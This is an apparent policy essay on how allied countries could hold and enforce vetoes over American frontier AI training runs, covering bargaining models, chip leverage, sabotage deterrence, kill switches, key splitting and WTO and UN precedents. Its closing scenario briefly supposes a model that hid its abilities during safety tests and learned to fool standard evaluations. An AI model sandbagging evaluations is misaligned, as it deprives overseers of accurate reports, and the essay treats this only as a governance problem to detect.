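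A group can also hand the decision to one person. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) points out that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias towards acting. But in the nine-member example, the tallest member would approve 30% of dangerous runs. A six-of-nine rule avoids leaving the decision to an extreme member and still uses what the others know.

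*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This is a fair objection to requiring permission for every new technology, but it is weaker for a training run that might kill everyone, because history could not include a mistake of that kind. The curse also remains if one capable developer stays outside the group. Nine members who required unanimity would almost never approve a dangerous run, but a tenth developer with equally reliable judgement and no duty to ask them would still go ahead with 30% of the dangerous runs it considered.

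## Making the leading party respect a veto

The nine members in the last example could count on one another to obey the vote. In practice, the leading party may join the group, lose a vote and start the training run anyway.

A simple model shows when it would. Let V be what the leading party gains by staying in an agreement, S what it would gain by going alone, and P the penalty it expects for doing so. If obeying a veto costs it c, it will obey as long as V − c is at least S − P. The most that a veto can cost before the leader ignores it is therefore

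V − (S − P)

Suppose the United States values an agreement with its allies at 100 and going alone at 90, and expects a penalty of 25 for going alone. Going alone is then worth 65, so the US will accept a veto that lowers the agreement's value to it by up to 35. If its lead grows, going alone might be worth 98 before the penalty, and the penalty might fall to 10 because the US would need its allies less. The US would then accept a loss of at most 12. A Dutch veto over a training run worth 20 to the US would work at first and fail a few years later under the same treaty, which is the commitment problem again.

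The limit applies to the total loss from all the vetoes the US expects. If it expects three, each with a loss of 15, the total of 45 exceeds 35, and it would do better to leave at once. P also depends on how likely the US thinks the penalty is. If it sees an even chance of a penalty of 50, that penalty counts as 25.

Part of what a president loses by obeying a veto is political. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He argues that the issue is too polarised and too strategically important, and that standing firm is an easy win at home. If a president loses 15 by giving in to a foreign government, regardless of what the run is worth, he will ignore every veto once the limit has fallen to 12. It might help if an American regulator heard the allies' objection and then gave the order to stop,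 so that the president didn't seem to be taking orders from abroad.

### Vetoes that a superpower can go around

The UN Security Council has had this problem for decades, because five of its members can veto a resolution but the US can act without one, alone or with allies. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models bargaining between a superpower and other states that hold vetoes. In the model, the superpower's ability to act alone helps it get agreements that the others would otherwise have vetoed, though these agreements are usually not exactly what it wants.

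Suppose the Dutch want the US to delay a training run by twelve months, and the US wants no delay. If going ahead without consent would be as bad for the US as a three-month delay, it will accept any delay up to three months. The Dutch would like longer, but even a short delay is better for them than none, so the two can settle on a delay within that range. If the US could not go ahead without consent, the Dutch could insist on a much longer delay.

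The two sides may also misjudge each other. Voeten finds that uncertainty about whether the superpower would act alone can lead it to do so, even though everyone would have preferred to avoid this. The Dutch might think that going ahead would be as bad for the US as a six-month delay, and insist on five months. If their estimate is too high, the US would go ahead, and both would be worse off than if they had agreed on two months.

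Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applies Voeten's argument to Syria. The US had threatened air strikes after a chemical attack, and Russia could veto any resolution authorising them. The two countries then agreed to take a plan for removing Syria's chemical weapons to the Security Council. A veto over AI could be useful in a similar way. The Dutch might get safeguards and a delay of a few months, even if they could never stop a training run the US was determined to carry out.

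The same problem affects the choice of voting rule. Most models of voting assume that somebody will enforce the result. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, drop this assumption, because nobody can force a sovereign country to comply. An outvoted country then obeys only if it expects to gain more from future cooperation than from disobeying now. In a simple version of this argument, if membership is worth b a year and δ is the weight that the country gives to next year relative to this one, it will accept a loss of up to

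bδ/(1 − δ)

If membership is worth 4 a year (b = 4) and δ is 0.9, the country will accept a loss of at most 36. If its growing lead reduces the value of membership to 1 a year, the country will accept a loss of at most 9.

The lack of an enforcer helps explain why so many international organisations require unanimity, which never obliges a member to carry out a decision it opposed. Unanimity is easy to sustain when members are deciding whether to act together, because a refusal leaves everyone free to carry on as before. But a veto over an American training run would require the US to give up something it could do by itself, so the US would have as much reason to disobey the veto as to disobey a majority that outvoted it.

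### Chips, markets and researchers

The allies' strongest leverage is probably their control of the chip supply. MacAskill's plan for Forethought lists threats that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could make to bring the US into a joint project. They could refuse to sell the US AI chips, lithography machines or other equipment, or threaten to supply China instead. The same threats could later make the US respect a veto, if it still needed the supplies.

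Lithography machines last for many years, so if the Dutch stopped selling new ones, existing factories would go on making chips. Withholding spare parts, maintenance, or materials that factories use up would have a faster effect. These materials include photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to transfer circuit patterns onto chips. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresists, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

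An embargo on chips does not affect those already in data centres. Suppose the leader's computing capacity doubles every year. One year into a total embargo, it would have half the capacity it had expected, and after two years a quarter, but it could still carry out any training run that its present machines could handle. An embargo is therefore better at preventing future runs than at stopping the current one.

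The US could also retaliate. The Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so Washington could cut off its supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but relies on American military support, so a threat from its government would be hard to believe. And an ally that sold to China might only make the race more dangerous.

MacAskill also treats the supply chain as a source of rewards. The allies could promise the US first access to the best chips, or even sell the most advanced ones only to the joint project. In the model, a benefit worth 10 that ends if the US ignores a veto has the same effect as a penalty worth 10. The promise is also easier to believe than the threat of a penalty, because the allies can keep it without starting a trade war.

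Closing a market to American AI is harder to sustain. Companies in the banning country would have to do without the best models while their foreign competitors used them, so the US might reasonably expect the ban to collapse within months. A ban on citizens working for American AI projects, another threat on MacAskill's list, would be difficult to enforce against researchers who already live in California, and some of them could become American citizens. He also mentions the more attractive possibility that foreign researchers might be more willing to help build AGI if the US would not end up completely dominant.

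The allies could instead threaten to build AGI themselves, which MacAskill compares to the creation of the European aircraft maker Airbus. The cost makes this threat hard to believe. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private investors put almost $286 billion into American AI in 2025. Five American technology companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to those sums, and recommends that they concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where reliability and control matter more than cost. Doing so would make a market ban less painful for the countries imposing it, though it would not threaten the American lead.

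Forethought's essay on the middle powers recommends that they invest in factories, robots, solar panels and batteries, because powerful AI makes these industries more valuable. This may last longer than the other sources of economic leverage, because even if an AI system quickly designed a replacement for a Dutch chipmaking machine, somebody would still have to build it.

### A coalition before the talks

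MacAskill proposes that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the US, which would give them more bargaining power.

Suppose the penalty of 25 in the first example consists of 10 from the Netherlands and 5 each from Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the Dutch accept a separate trade deal from the US, the penalty falls to 15, and the most the US can lose from a veto falls from 35 to 25. The three remaining countries would then be less likely to win the confrontation, so each would have more reason to accept its own deal. The US has plenty of leverage, including tariffs and military protection. The allies would be harder to divide if they agreed in advance to share their losses and penalise any member that left.

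Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens designed a much larger coalition of this kind in 2025. It would try to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, and it could start without the US or China. Their earlier work, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that middle powers are largely unable to pressure a superpower on their own.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. On recent figures, the EU and India could narrowly meet both conditions by themselves. Without India, population would be the main obstacle. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have well over a quarter of the world's GDP but less than a tenth of its people. The threshold protects the first countries to sign, since they would not have to confront a superpower until enough others had joined.

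Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If any country crossed one of a series of red lines in AI research, members would jointly impose heavier penalties, starting with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim the right to self-defense.

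Because the penalties for crossing each red line are set in advance, members would have less to vote on when a superpower started a forbidden training run. They would still have to agree that it had crossed the line, and a government that feared the cost of an embargo might be tempted to find the evidence inconclusive.

The hope is that staying out would hurt a country more as the coalition grew, until either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining and the last ones outside would have to give in. But a superpower that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world might value going alone far more than membership. If membership is worth 100 (V) and going alone is worth 150 (S), the expected penalty has to exceed 50 before the superpower will obey any veto that sets it back. Amadori and colleagues accept that even complete economic isolation might not be enough to deter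 a superpower by that stage, which is why they want the coalition to form early.

Leicht has doubts about the plan, but he calls it "admirably honest" about what changing American policy would take, namely threatening to sabotage the critical digital infrastructure of a former ally.

### Sabotage as a veto without a treaty

A state that can wreck another country's data centres does not need an agreement to stop a training run. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone. On this view, they will try to prevent it with cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even physical attacks on the computers and power supplies it needs for training.

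In the model, this threat reduces the value of going alone. If sabotage would ruin the American project 30% of the time, S falls from 98 to about 69. With the penalty still at 10, the most the US can lose from a veto rises from 12 to about 41.

Only states that can carry out the attack have this veto, which might include China and Russia but probably not New Zealand. No rule limits the threat to a few decisions or requires the attacker to give reasons. The threat is also a poor way to impose conditions. China might accept an American training run with certain safeguards, but without inspectors it could not tell whether they were in place.

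The US could make its machines harder to find or spread a training run over several sites. It could also threaten to retaliate, so an attack might start a war between nuclear powers. A rival would take that risk only if it thought losing the race would be about as bad as such a war. An attacker with poor intelligence might also destroy a data centre that wasn't training anything dangerous.

Some proposals would deliberately make data centres vulnerable. Forethought mentions the idea of putting American data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space. US partners could then threaten the data centres as leverage, and an attack in orbit would not endanger civilians nearby. Forethought also recommends that middle powers with nuclear weapons keep the ability to strike back after an attack, for leverage rather than with the aim of using it.

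A treaty can set limits on sabotage. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's September draft treaty, the one with the fifteen-member council, allows members to use cyberattacks, seize chips and launch military strikes to stop a forbidden project. Except in an emergency, they must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They must limit harm to civilians where practical, and they may not use an attack as a pretext for taking territory. A leading party that knew these rules would have a better idea of what might provoke an attack.

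### Data centres and kill switches

Physical safeguards can make it difficult for a leader to continue after it decides to break an agreement. In MacAskill's plan, half of the joint project's computing capacity would be in the US and the rest in other founding countries. All the founders would have access to kill switches and share control of the model's weights. He wants the switches and the shared control mainly in case the US seizes the data centres after the project creates AGI.

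Spreading the data centres across countries is the simplest of these measures. The Dutch police can shut down a data centre in Rotterdam whether or not the US agrees. If the US left the project and lost the half of the machines that are abroad, a four-month training run might take eight months. But this would only slow the US down, since the American half would still work. MacAskill keeps half the machines in the US because it makes the project more attractive to Americans, and electricity is generally cheaper there.

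His draft treaty is worded less carefully. It puts half of the capacity in the US and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Because the US is a founding member, a literal reading would allow every data centre to be in the US.

It is also unclear whether access to the kill switches would let each founder turn off every data centre or only those on its own territory, or whether all nine would have to act together. If any founder can use the switch alone, it gives that founder much more power than its vote does. New Zealand would have about 2% of the votes if the eight allies divided their 15% equally, yet it could stop a run that everyone else wanted. If all nine have to act together, the US can block any use of the switches against itself.

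A switch that any three founders could operate together might be a good compromise. It would have the same effect as requiring seven approvals out of nine, which blocked almost all the dangerous runs in the earlier example and far fewer safe ones than unanimity did. It would also work after a run had started.

The founders would need to design the switch so that the host could not easily disconnect it. They could have the machines run only while they keep receiving permission, so that cutting the cable that carries it turns them off. If the machines instead ran until they received an order to stop, the US could cut the cable to block the order. If each permission lasted 24 hours, a 100-day run would need 100 renewals. But a broken cable, or a cyberattack on a few of the offices that send the permission, could interrupt a safe run, so the operators would have to save their work often.

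The draft treaty left out both the switches and the shared control of the weights. It also makes enforcing the project's agreements a major decision, so the US could block any attempt to enforce them against itself. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AGI treaty could likewise leave the engineering of the switches to an annex, but the treaty itself would have to specify who may use them and that they may do so without a vote.

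### A key in nine parts

MacAskill would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could read them. The standard cryptographic method for this is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979.

The weights are a huge file, so splitting the key that unlocks them is easier than splitting the weights themselves. The project encrypts the file with a key, a long random number, and deletes every readable copy. It then splits the key into nine shares, gives one to each founder and deletes the original key.

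Suppose first that any two founders should be able to recover the key, and that the key is 7. The project picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the Dutch the point (1, 10) and the Japanese the point (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. The Dutch alone have one point, and a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere.

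To require six founders, the project uses a curve with more bends:

y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key and a₁ to a₅ are random numbers. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore k, but five points fit a curve for every possible key. In practice, the computer divides each result by a large prime number and keeps only the remainder, so even five founders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

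The method lets any four founders keep the weights locked regardless of their equity, just as the founders' condition lets any four block a major decision. The US might object that any six of the allies could also unlock the weights without it, although they would need a copy of the encrypted file and enough chips to run the model.

Secret sharing protects a stored model better than one in use. Chips need the weights in readable form to run or train a model, so a government that seized a working data centre could try to copy the weights from the machines. If six founders combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can keep the key. Special hardware could use the key without revealing it, but the founders would then have to trust the hardware. MacAskill includes shared control of the weights only "if technically feasible".

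### Chips that need several signatures

Another approach is to build the agreement into the chips. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described a design they called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second processor would monitor an AI chip and enforce rules on its use. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering, and updates could change the rules.

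If nine governments shared control of the updates, each chip could store nine public keys for checking the governments' digital signatures. Its rules might bar it from training runs above a certain number of FLOP without a permit. The chip would accept a permit, or a change to its rules, only if at least six governments had signed it. It would also need a counter that nobody could turn back, so that the host couldn't reload an older, looser set of rules.

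This technology is still at the research stage, though some of the parts exist. AI chips already check signatures on their built-in software, and Nvidia's H100 has a mode that protects data while the chip processes it. It is much harder to make an enclosure that would withstand a government with months to take it apart in a laboratory. The chips would also need a reliable way to detect that thousands of them were working on the same run. Petrie and colleagues themselves call the design technically challenging, and there is no public sign that any frontier data centre gives several governments this kind of control.

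Even if factories started making such chips tomorrow, the old ones would remain. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has the controls. After three years, seven eighths of the stock would have them, but the remaining eighth would have as much computing power as the entire stock had at the start.

Better training methods would make those older chips more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that improved algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. It also questions whether states would accept the monitoring that international restrictions require, and suggests that steering AI towards uses that help defenders may be more feasible than limiting its abilities.

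### What the host can still do

The host country controls the site of a data centre, so the US could send engineers to remove a kill switch in Texas, and the allies could not send anyone to stop them. The switch would still be useful if removing it took longer than the allies needed to respond. If removal took six months and the allies noticed in the first week, they could cut off supplies while the American machines were idle. A kill switch therefore works best together with the economic levers.

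US researchers would also remember how they trained the model, so they could train another without the old weights. On half of the machines, a four-month run would take eight months. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year. If that rate held, the same run started a year later would take less than three months. After that, the locked weights would give the allies little leverage.

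A secret training run avoids most of these controls. The allies cannot penalize a run they do not know about. If they have a 40% chance of noticing a forbidden run, the expected value of a penalty of 25 is only 10, and the most the US can lose from a veto in the first example falls from 35 to 20. A veto-holder therefore needs advance notice of large runs, and preferably its own inspectors at the site.

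Britain recently learned how easily a host government can interrupt the flow of information. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests leading models before their release. The institute cannot block a release, but a British veto would depend heavily on an institution like it.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September 2026. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the US had access at that time. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

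Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". The request did not need a new law, and the British government had no formal way to overrule it.

The US reversed the decision in October, as Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported on 11 October, citing the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the restored access the next day and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV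 Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, but he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

The June restrictions on Anthropic had a similar effect on foreign access. When the US lifted them, Mythos 5 returned only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Meanwhile, the US was setting up a voluntary system for its own officials to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

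A country with a consent right could protect itself by making consent conditional on access. If its inspectors could not examine a model or a planned run, the law would treat consent as refused. The US would then have to let the inspectors in or break the agreement openly, and the other members would know in time to respond. Britain did not have this option in September because the American companies did not need its consent.

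## Hold-up, deadlock and the rules that limit them

A veto can cause an agreement to fail even if the leading party respects the veto. For example, the Netherlands might refuse to approve an American training run because it thinks the model could help someone make a pathogen, which is the kind of danger the veto exists to prevent. Or it might engage in hold-up, using the veto to win an unrelated concession such as the removal of an American tariff on Dutch steel.

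One way to tell a real safety objection from hold-up is to ask what would make the government withdraw it. Better safeguards would satisfy a government worried about pathogens, but a lower tariff would not, because the model would be just as dangerous. Whether an objection is hold-up also depends on the veto's purpose. If the two countries had created the veto to protect the Dutch share of AI income, using it in a dispute over that income would be legitimate. Using a safety veto that way would be hold-up, so the treaty needs to state the veto's purpose.

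### Eight small demands

Suppose that each of the eight US allies in the nine-founder joint project can veto the project's first large training run. In the previous section's compliance model, the US gains 35 from staying in. Each ally now asks, in return for its consent, for a concession that would reduce this gain by 5. The US would do better to grant any one of these than to leave, but all eight together would reduce the gain by 40. The US therefore leaves and the project fails, although each request was small. If each ally had asked for 4, the total would have been 32 and the US would have stayed.

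Dealing with the allies one at a time would not help. Suppose the US had paid seven of them 35 in all and could not get it back. It would still gain 35 by staying, so it would pay the eighth 5 as well and end up 5 worse off than if it had left at the start. A government that foresaw this would not make the first payment.

The allies might ask for less if they knew the American limit, but they have to guess it. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 70. If their demands add up to X, the US accepts with probability 1 − X/70, so an ally that asks for x can expect

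x(1 − X/70)

Taking the other demands as given, the ally does best by asking for x = 70 − X. If all eight reason this way, each asks for 70/9, or about 7.8, for a total of about 62, and the US stays only 11% of the time. A single negotiator for all eight would ask for 35 and succeed half the time, so each ally could expect about 2.2, compared with 0.9 from bargaining separately. Separate vetoes therefore hurt the allies too, because each ignores the damage its demand does to the other seven.

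The US could also leave and invite only the more reasonable allies into a new project. Forethought describes how the major trading powers did something similar in the 1990s. When some members of the old world trade agreement, the GATT, balked at new commitments, the major powers withdrew and founded the World Trade Organization (WTO). The other members had to accept the WTO's terms or lose the benefits of trading with the major powers under the GATT.

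### Why hold-up is hard to prove

A government that blocks a training run to win a tariff cut will ask for more safety tests rather than admit its motive, and asking for more tests is nearly always reasonable. Even a government that is sincerely worried about safety may accept a tariff cut if someone offers one.

Even when a state is open about its motives, it can remain unclear whether its veto is hold-up. Any one of the WTO's 166 members can block most of its decisions. In February 2024, India blocked an investment agreement that 126 members wanted to add to WTO law, although it would have bound only the countries that joined it. Van den Bossche (2025) reports in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* that the 126 were frustrated by a veto based on "unrelated" grievances. The veto looked like hold-up to them, but India saw it as a matter of principle, having long argued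 that the WTO should not take up new subjects until it had dealt with older ones that mattered to developing countries.

Suspicion also makes honest objections less useful. In the earlier voting example, one run in ten was dangerous, and a member honestly objected to 10% of safe runs and 70% of dangerous ones. About 44% of its objections therefore concerned a dangerous run. If it also invents an objection to one in five of the runs it would otherwise approve, that share falls to 23%. The other members can't tell which objections those are, so they have reason to take all of them less seriously. The leading party can also dismiss an honest objection by calling it blackmail.

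### What a delay costs

If a rival is four months behind and a dispute stops the leader's work for five months, the rival ends up a month ahead. A dispute over one training run would usually set the leader back less, because its researchers can work on other things in the meantime. If they kept up half their usual pace, a five-month dispute would shorten the lead by two and a half months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. The estimate measures how long Chinese developers took to match the best American score on an index that combines many benchmarks. It does not cover unreleased models, and it is now almost a year old. A dispute that stopped all American work for five months would reduce a seven-month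 lead to two months and eliminate a four-month lead.

An objector has bargaining power even if it would lose the final vote, because delay harms the other side. If the US loses 7 units of value for each month of delay, it would rather grant a favour worth 5 than argue for a month.

People who want to halt frontier AI, including PauseAI and the MIRI researchers who drafted the treaties discussed earlier, see delay as the purpose of a veto. In their view, if the next system might kill everyone, a deadlock that delays it by five months is a success, and a longer one is better.

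Their argument is strongest if the rival has to stop as well, which is why MIRI's November draft would bind both the US and China. If only the leader has to stop and the rival is four months behind, even a permanent veto postpones the dangerous system by about four months. That time might still be valuable, but afterwards the decision would belong to a developer the veto-holders might have no power over.

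### Four vetoes in practice

Under the liberum veto, a single deputy in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Władysław Siciński first used it to break up a session in 1652, when he refused to let the session run past its time limit. Nobles valued the veto as a protection against the king, but by the eighteenth century foreign powers were paying deputies to use it, and it blocked taxes and army reforms. Only one session passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

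Poland had other weaknesses, but the veto made it cheap to keep the country weak. A state behind in AI would have a similar motive to pay one founder of a joint project to keep objecting. The Polish rule was also unusually destructive because an objection to one law cancelled all the others. A veto over AI should stop only the disputed run.

The Baruch Plan failed partly because of a dispute over whether a country could veto its own punishment. In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. Countries that broke the rules could be punished, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape punishment. The US would give up its atomic bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto, since it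 expected America's friends to outvote it. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

Both sides had a point. A permanent member that cheated could use the veto to protect itself, but without the veto a hostile majority could punish a country that had done nothing wrong. Another obstacle was that the Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

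The WTO stopped losing countries from vetoing rulings in trade disputes, but a veto over the appointment of judges later undermined this reform. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to drop it, a rule called reverse consensus. Since the winner is unlikely to agree, the loser cannot block the ruling. But appointing the judges who hear appeals requires ordinary consensus, which any member can prevent. The US blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which by December 2019 no longer had the three judges it needs to hear a case.

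A country that loses a WTO case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot sit. There have been 25 such appeals, according to a WTO official quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The US filed one in February 2026 after losing a case about its tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

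On 24 November 2026, the US blocked a proposal from 132 members to start filling the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, the 102nd time that the proposal had failed. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the US objected that the judges had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. The US says it has identified 56 examples of this.

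The most recent case is Iran, whose UN sanctions the Security Council lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Russia or China could have vetoed reimposing them in the usual way, so the Council's resolution included a "snapback" clause. If any country in the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted (Mishra 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). France, Germany and Britain reported a breach on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the relief, short of the nine votes needed.

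The sanctions returned on 27 September without a further decision. Russia and China could not have stopped them even with five more votes, because Britain, France or the US could have vetoed the relief. The three European countries had offered to extend the clause if Iran resumed talks with the US and met its obligations to inspectors, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Without an extension, they could use the clause only until it expired in October.

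Russia and China still deny that the sanctions on Iran are legally in force. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the committee in charge of the sanctions has no chair and cannot work. On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to look for violations. Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning, but they could make enforcement harder.

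### Remedies and what they give up

The simplest way to limit hold-up is to let members block fewer decisions. If eight allies can each veto ten decisions a year, they have eighty chances to demand something in return for their consent. If they can each veto only two, they have sixteen. But a short list of decisions subject to veto can leave out a dangerous activity. If the list covered only training runs and the release of weights, a company could still use a finished model to design its successor without facing a veto.

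Procedural decisions should stay off the list of decisions open to veto, because a member can use a veto over procedure to undo the other rules. Van den Bossche describes how the US once blocked the agenda of a WTO meeting that was due to set up a panel for Venezuela. Under reverse consensus, the US could not have blocked the panel itself. He suggests considering a vote when a member abuses its veto over procedural decisions, including the appointment of judges.

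A treaty could also require objectors to give written safety reasons. WTO members that object to a panel's report must explain why in writing at least ten days before the meeting that considers it. In 2024, China went further and suggested asking any member that blocked a decision for clear and convincing reasons. Written reasons make hold-up a little riskier. If the Dutch object because of pathogens and then give way after a tariff cut, with no change to the model, the other members will remember. But the US has explained its position on the Appellate Body many times, and its seats are still empty. A full explanation might also reveal secret intelligence or show criminals how to misuse the model.

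Poorer countries have resisted even mild conditions of this kind. The African, Caribbean and Pacific members of the WTO objected to a proposal for "responsible" consensus, arguing that the existing rule protects the smallest and most vulnerable countries from powerful ones. They have good reason to worry about who would decide whether an objection was responsible.

Alternatively, an objection could block a run only if an independent panel of experts certified that it concerned a real danger. This would stop the crudest hold-up but transfer much of the veto to the experts, who might miss a danger that one country's evaluators had found. The panel should therefore accept an objection if the danger is plausible, even if the objector has not proved it.

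A member could also block the appointment of the experts. Diplomats told The National that Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the Iran panel in April 2026. WTO rules prevent this for the panels that first hear a dispute, but not for the Appellate Body. If the parties cannot agree on the panellists within twenty days, either can ask the Director-General to choose them.

Deadlines prevent endless argument, but whoever prefers the default outcome can gain by stalling until the deadline passes. If a training run starts automatically after sixty days, the US can answer questions slowly, whereas if the run is cancelled after sixty days, the Dutch can keep asking them. WTO members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads. The agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026 because members could not reach consensus on renewing it, so the countries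 that wanted it to end had only to withhold their consent. MIRI's thirty-day emergency limits have the same weakness. Intelsat's rule was milder because its sixty-day deadline lowered the number of votes needed instead of deciding the matter automatically.

Requiring several objectors leaves a single country with almost no bargaining power. Under the usual rule in the EU's Council, where governments vote on laws, at least four members must vote against a proposal to block it. Forethought explains that this keeps the three largest from having a veto. If three of the eight allies had to object to stop a run, the US would need the consent of only six. It could turn down an ally that demanded 5 and look for one that asked for less, unless three of them held out together. Requiring several objectors also reduces the harm from honest mistakes, as the voting example showed. But a country could no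 longer protect itself on its own against a danger that mainly threatened its own people. And if exactly three allies had good reasons to object, the US would have to buy off only one of them.

Another remedy is to fix the payments in advance. The treaty could give each ally benefits worth 4, which would leave the US with 3 of its original 35. The allies should get these benefits however they vote, because paying them only for approval would bribe them to ignore danger. But they could still use their vetoes to demand more, so the treaty would also have to ban side deals, which governments can fairly easily disguise as ordinary trade policy. The payments might also become too large. If a growing lead reduced the American gain from staying in the treaty to 12, payments totalling 32 would drive the US out.

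Under reverse consensus, a decision stands unless every member agrees to overturn it. This can destroy a veto if the decision it protects is to allow a training run. If the rule protects a halt instead, it can make the veto stronger, because any ally can prolong the halt and demand a favour for ending it.

Reverse consensus is probably most useful for penalties. If the US started a run that the project had forbidden, the allies' export restrictions would apply unless all nine founders agreed to drop them, so the US could not veto them. But mistakes are hard to correct. WTO members cannot block rulings but can adopt official interpretations of the treaties, and *Arrested Norm Development* notes that they have not adopted one in thirty years. Under the same rule, one ally could keep an undeserved penalty in force, and the US might refuse to join on those terms, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.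 Letting each penalty lapse after a year unless a majority renewed it would reduce that risk.

### From objection to decision

Suppose the US proposes a training run, and Dutch evaluators report that an earlier version of the model hid some of its abilities during tests, but the other founders' evaluators found nothing wrong. The table shows what happens if the Dutch start with a veto of their own and the treaty adds one rule at a time.

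| Rule | If the Dutch only want a tariff cut | If the danger is real and only the Dutch have noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Short list that includes training runs | They can block the run | They can block the run |
| Written safety reasons | They can block it with an invented reason | They can block it if they can reveal their evidence |
| Expert certification | The run goes ahead unless they fool the experts | The run goes ahead if the experts miss the danger too |
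| Run starts after 60 days | They can delay it by 60 days | They can delay it by 60 days |
| Three objectors needed | The run goes ahead unless two others join them | The run goes ahead unless they persuade two others |
| Fixed payments and no side deals | They gain little by blocking it | They can block it |
| Run goes ahead unless all agree to stop it | The run goes ahead | The run goes ahead |
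| Halt continues until all agree to lift it | They can hold out for the tariff cut | They can keep the run stopped |

Apart from fixed payments, the rules that best limit hold-up also weaken the veto when a single country is right to object. One compromise would let one country delay a training run but require three to block it permanently.

The US would submit its plan on day 0. The Dutch would have until day 10 to object in writing, with any secret evidence going only to the experts. If the founders had not agreed on the experts by day 20, the head of the project would choose them. The experts would repeat the usual tests and add one designed by the Dutch, since the model may have learned to fool the usual ones. They would report by day 50, and the founders would vote on day 60. The run could not start before then, and the countdown would pause whenever the US withheld access to the model.

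If the new test revealed hidden abilities, the Dutch would probably find two allies. If it revealed nothing, the run would go ahead, even if the Dutch were right. They would have given up a permanent veto for a two-month delay and a chance to persuade the others, which would leave them less protected.

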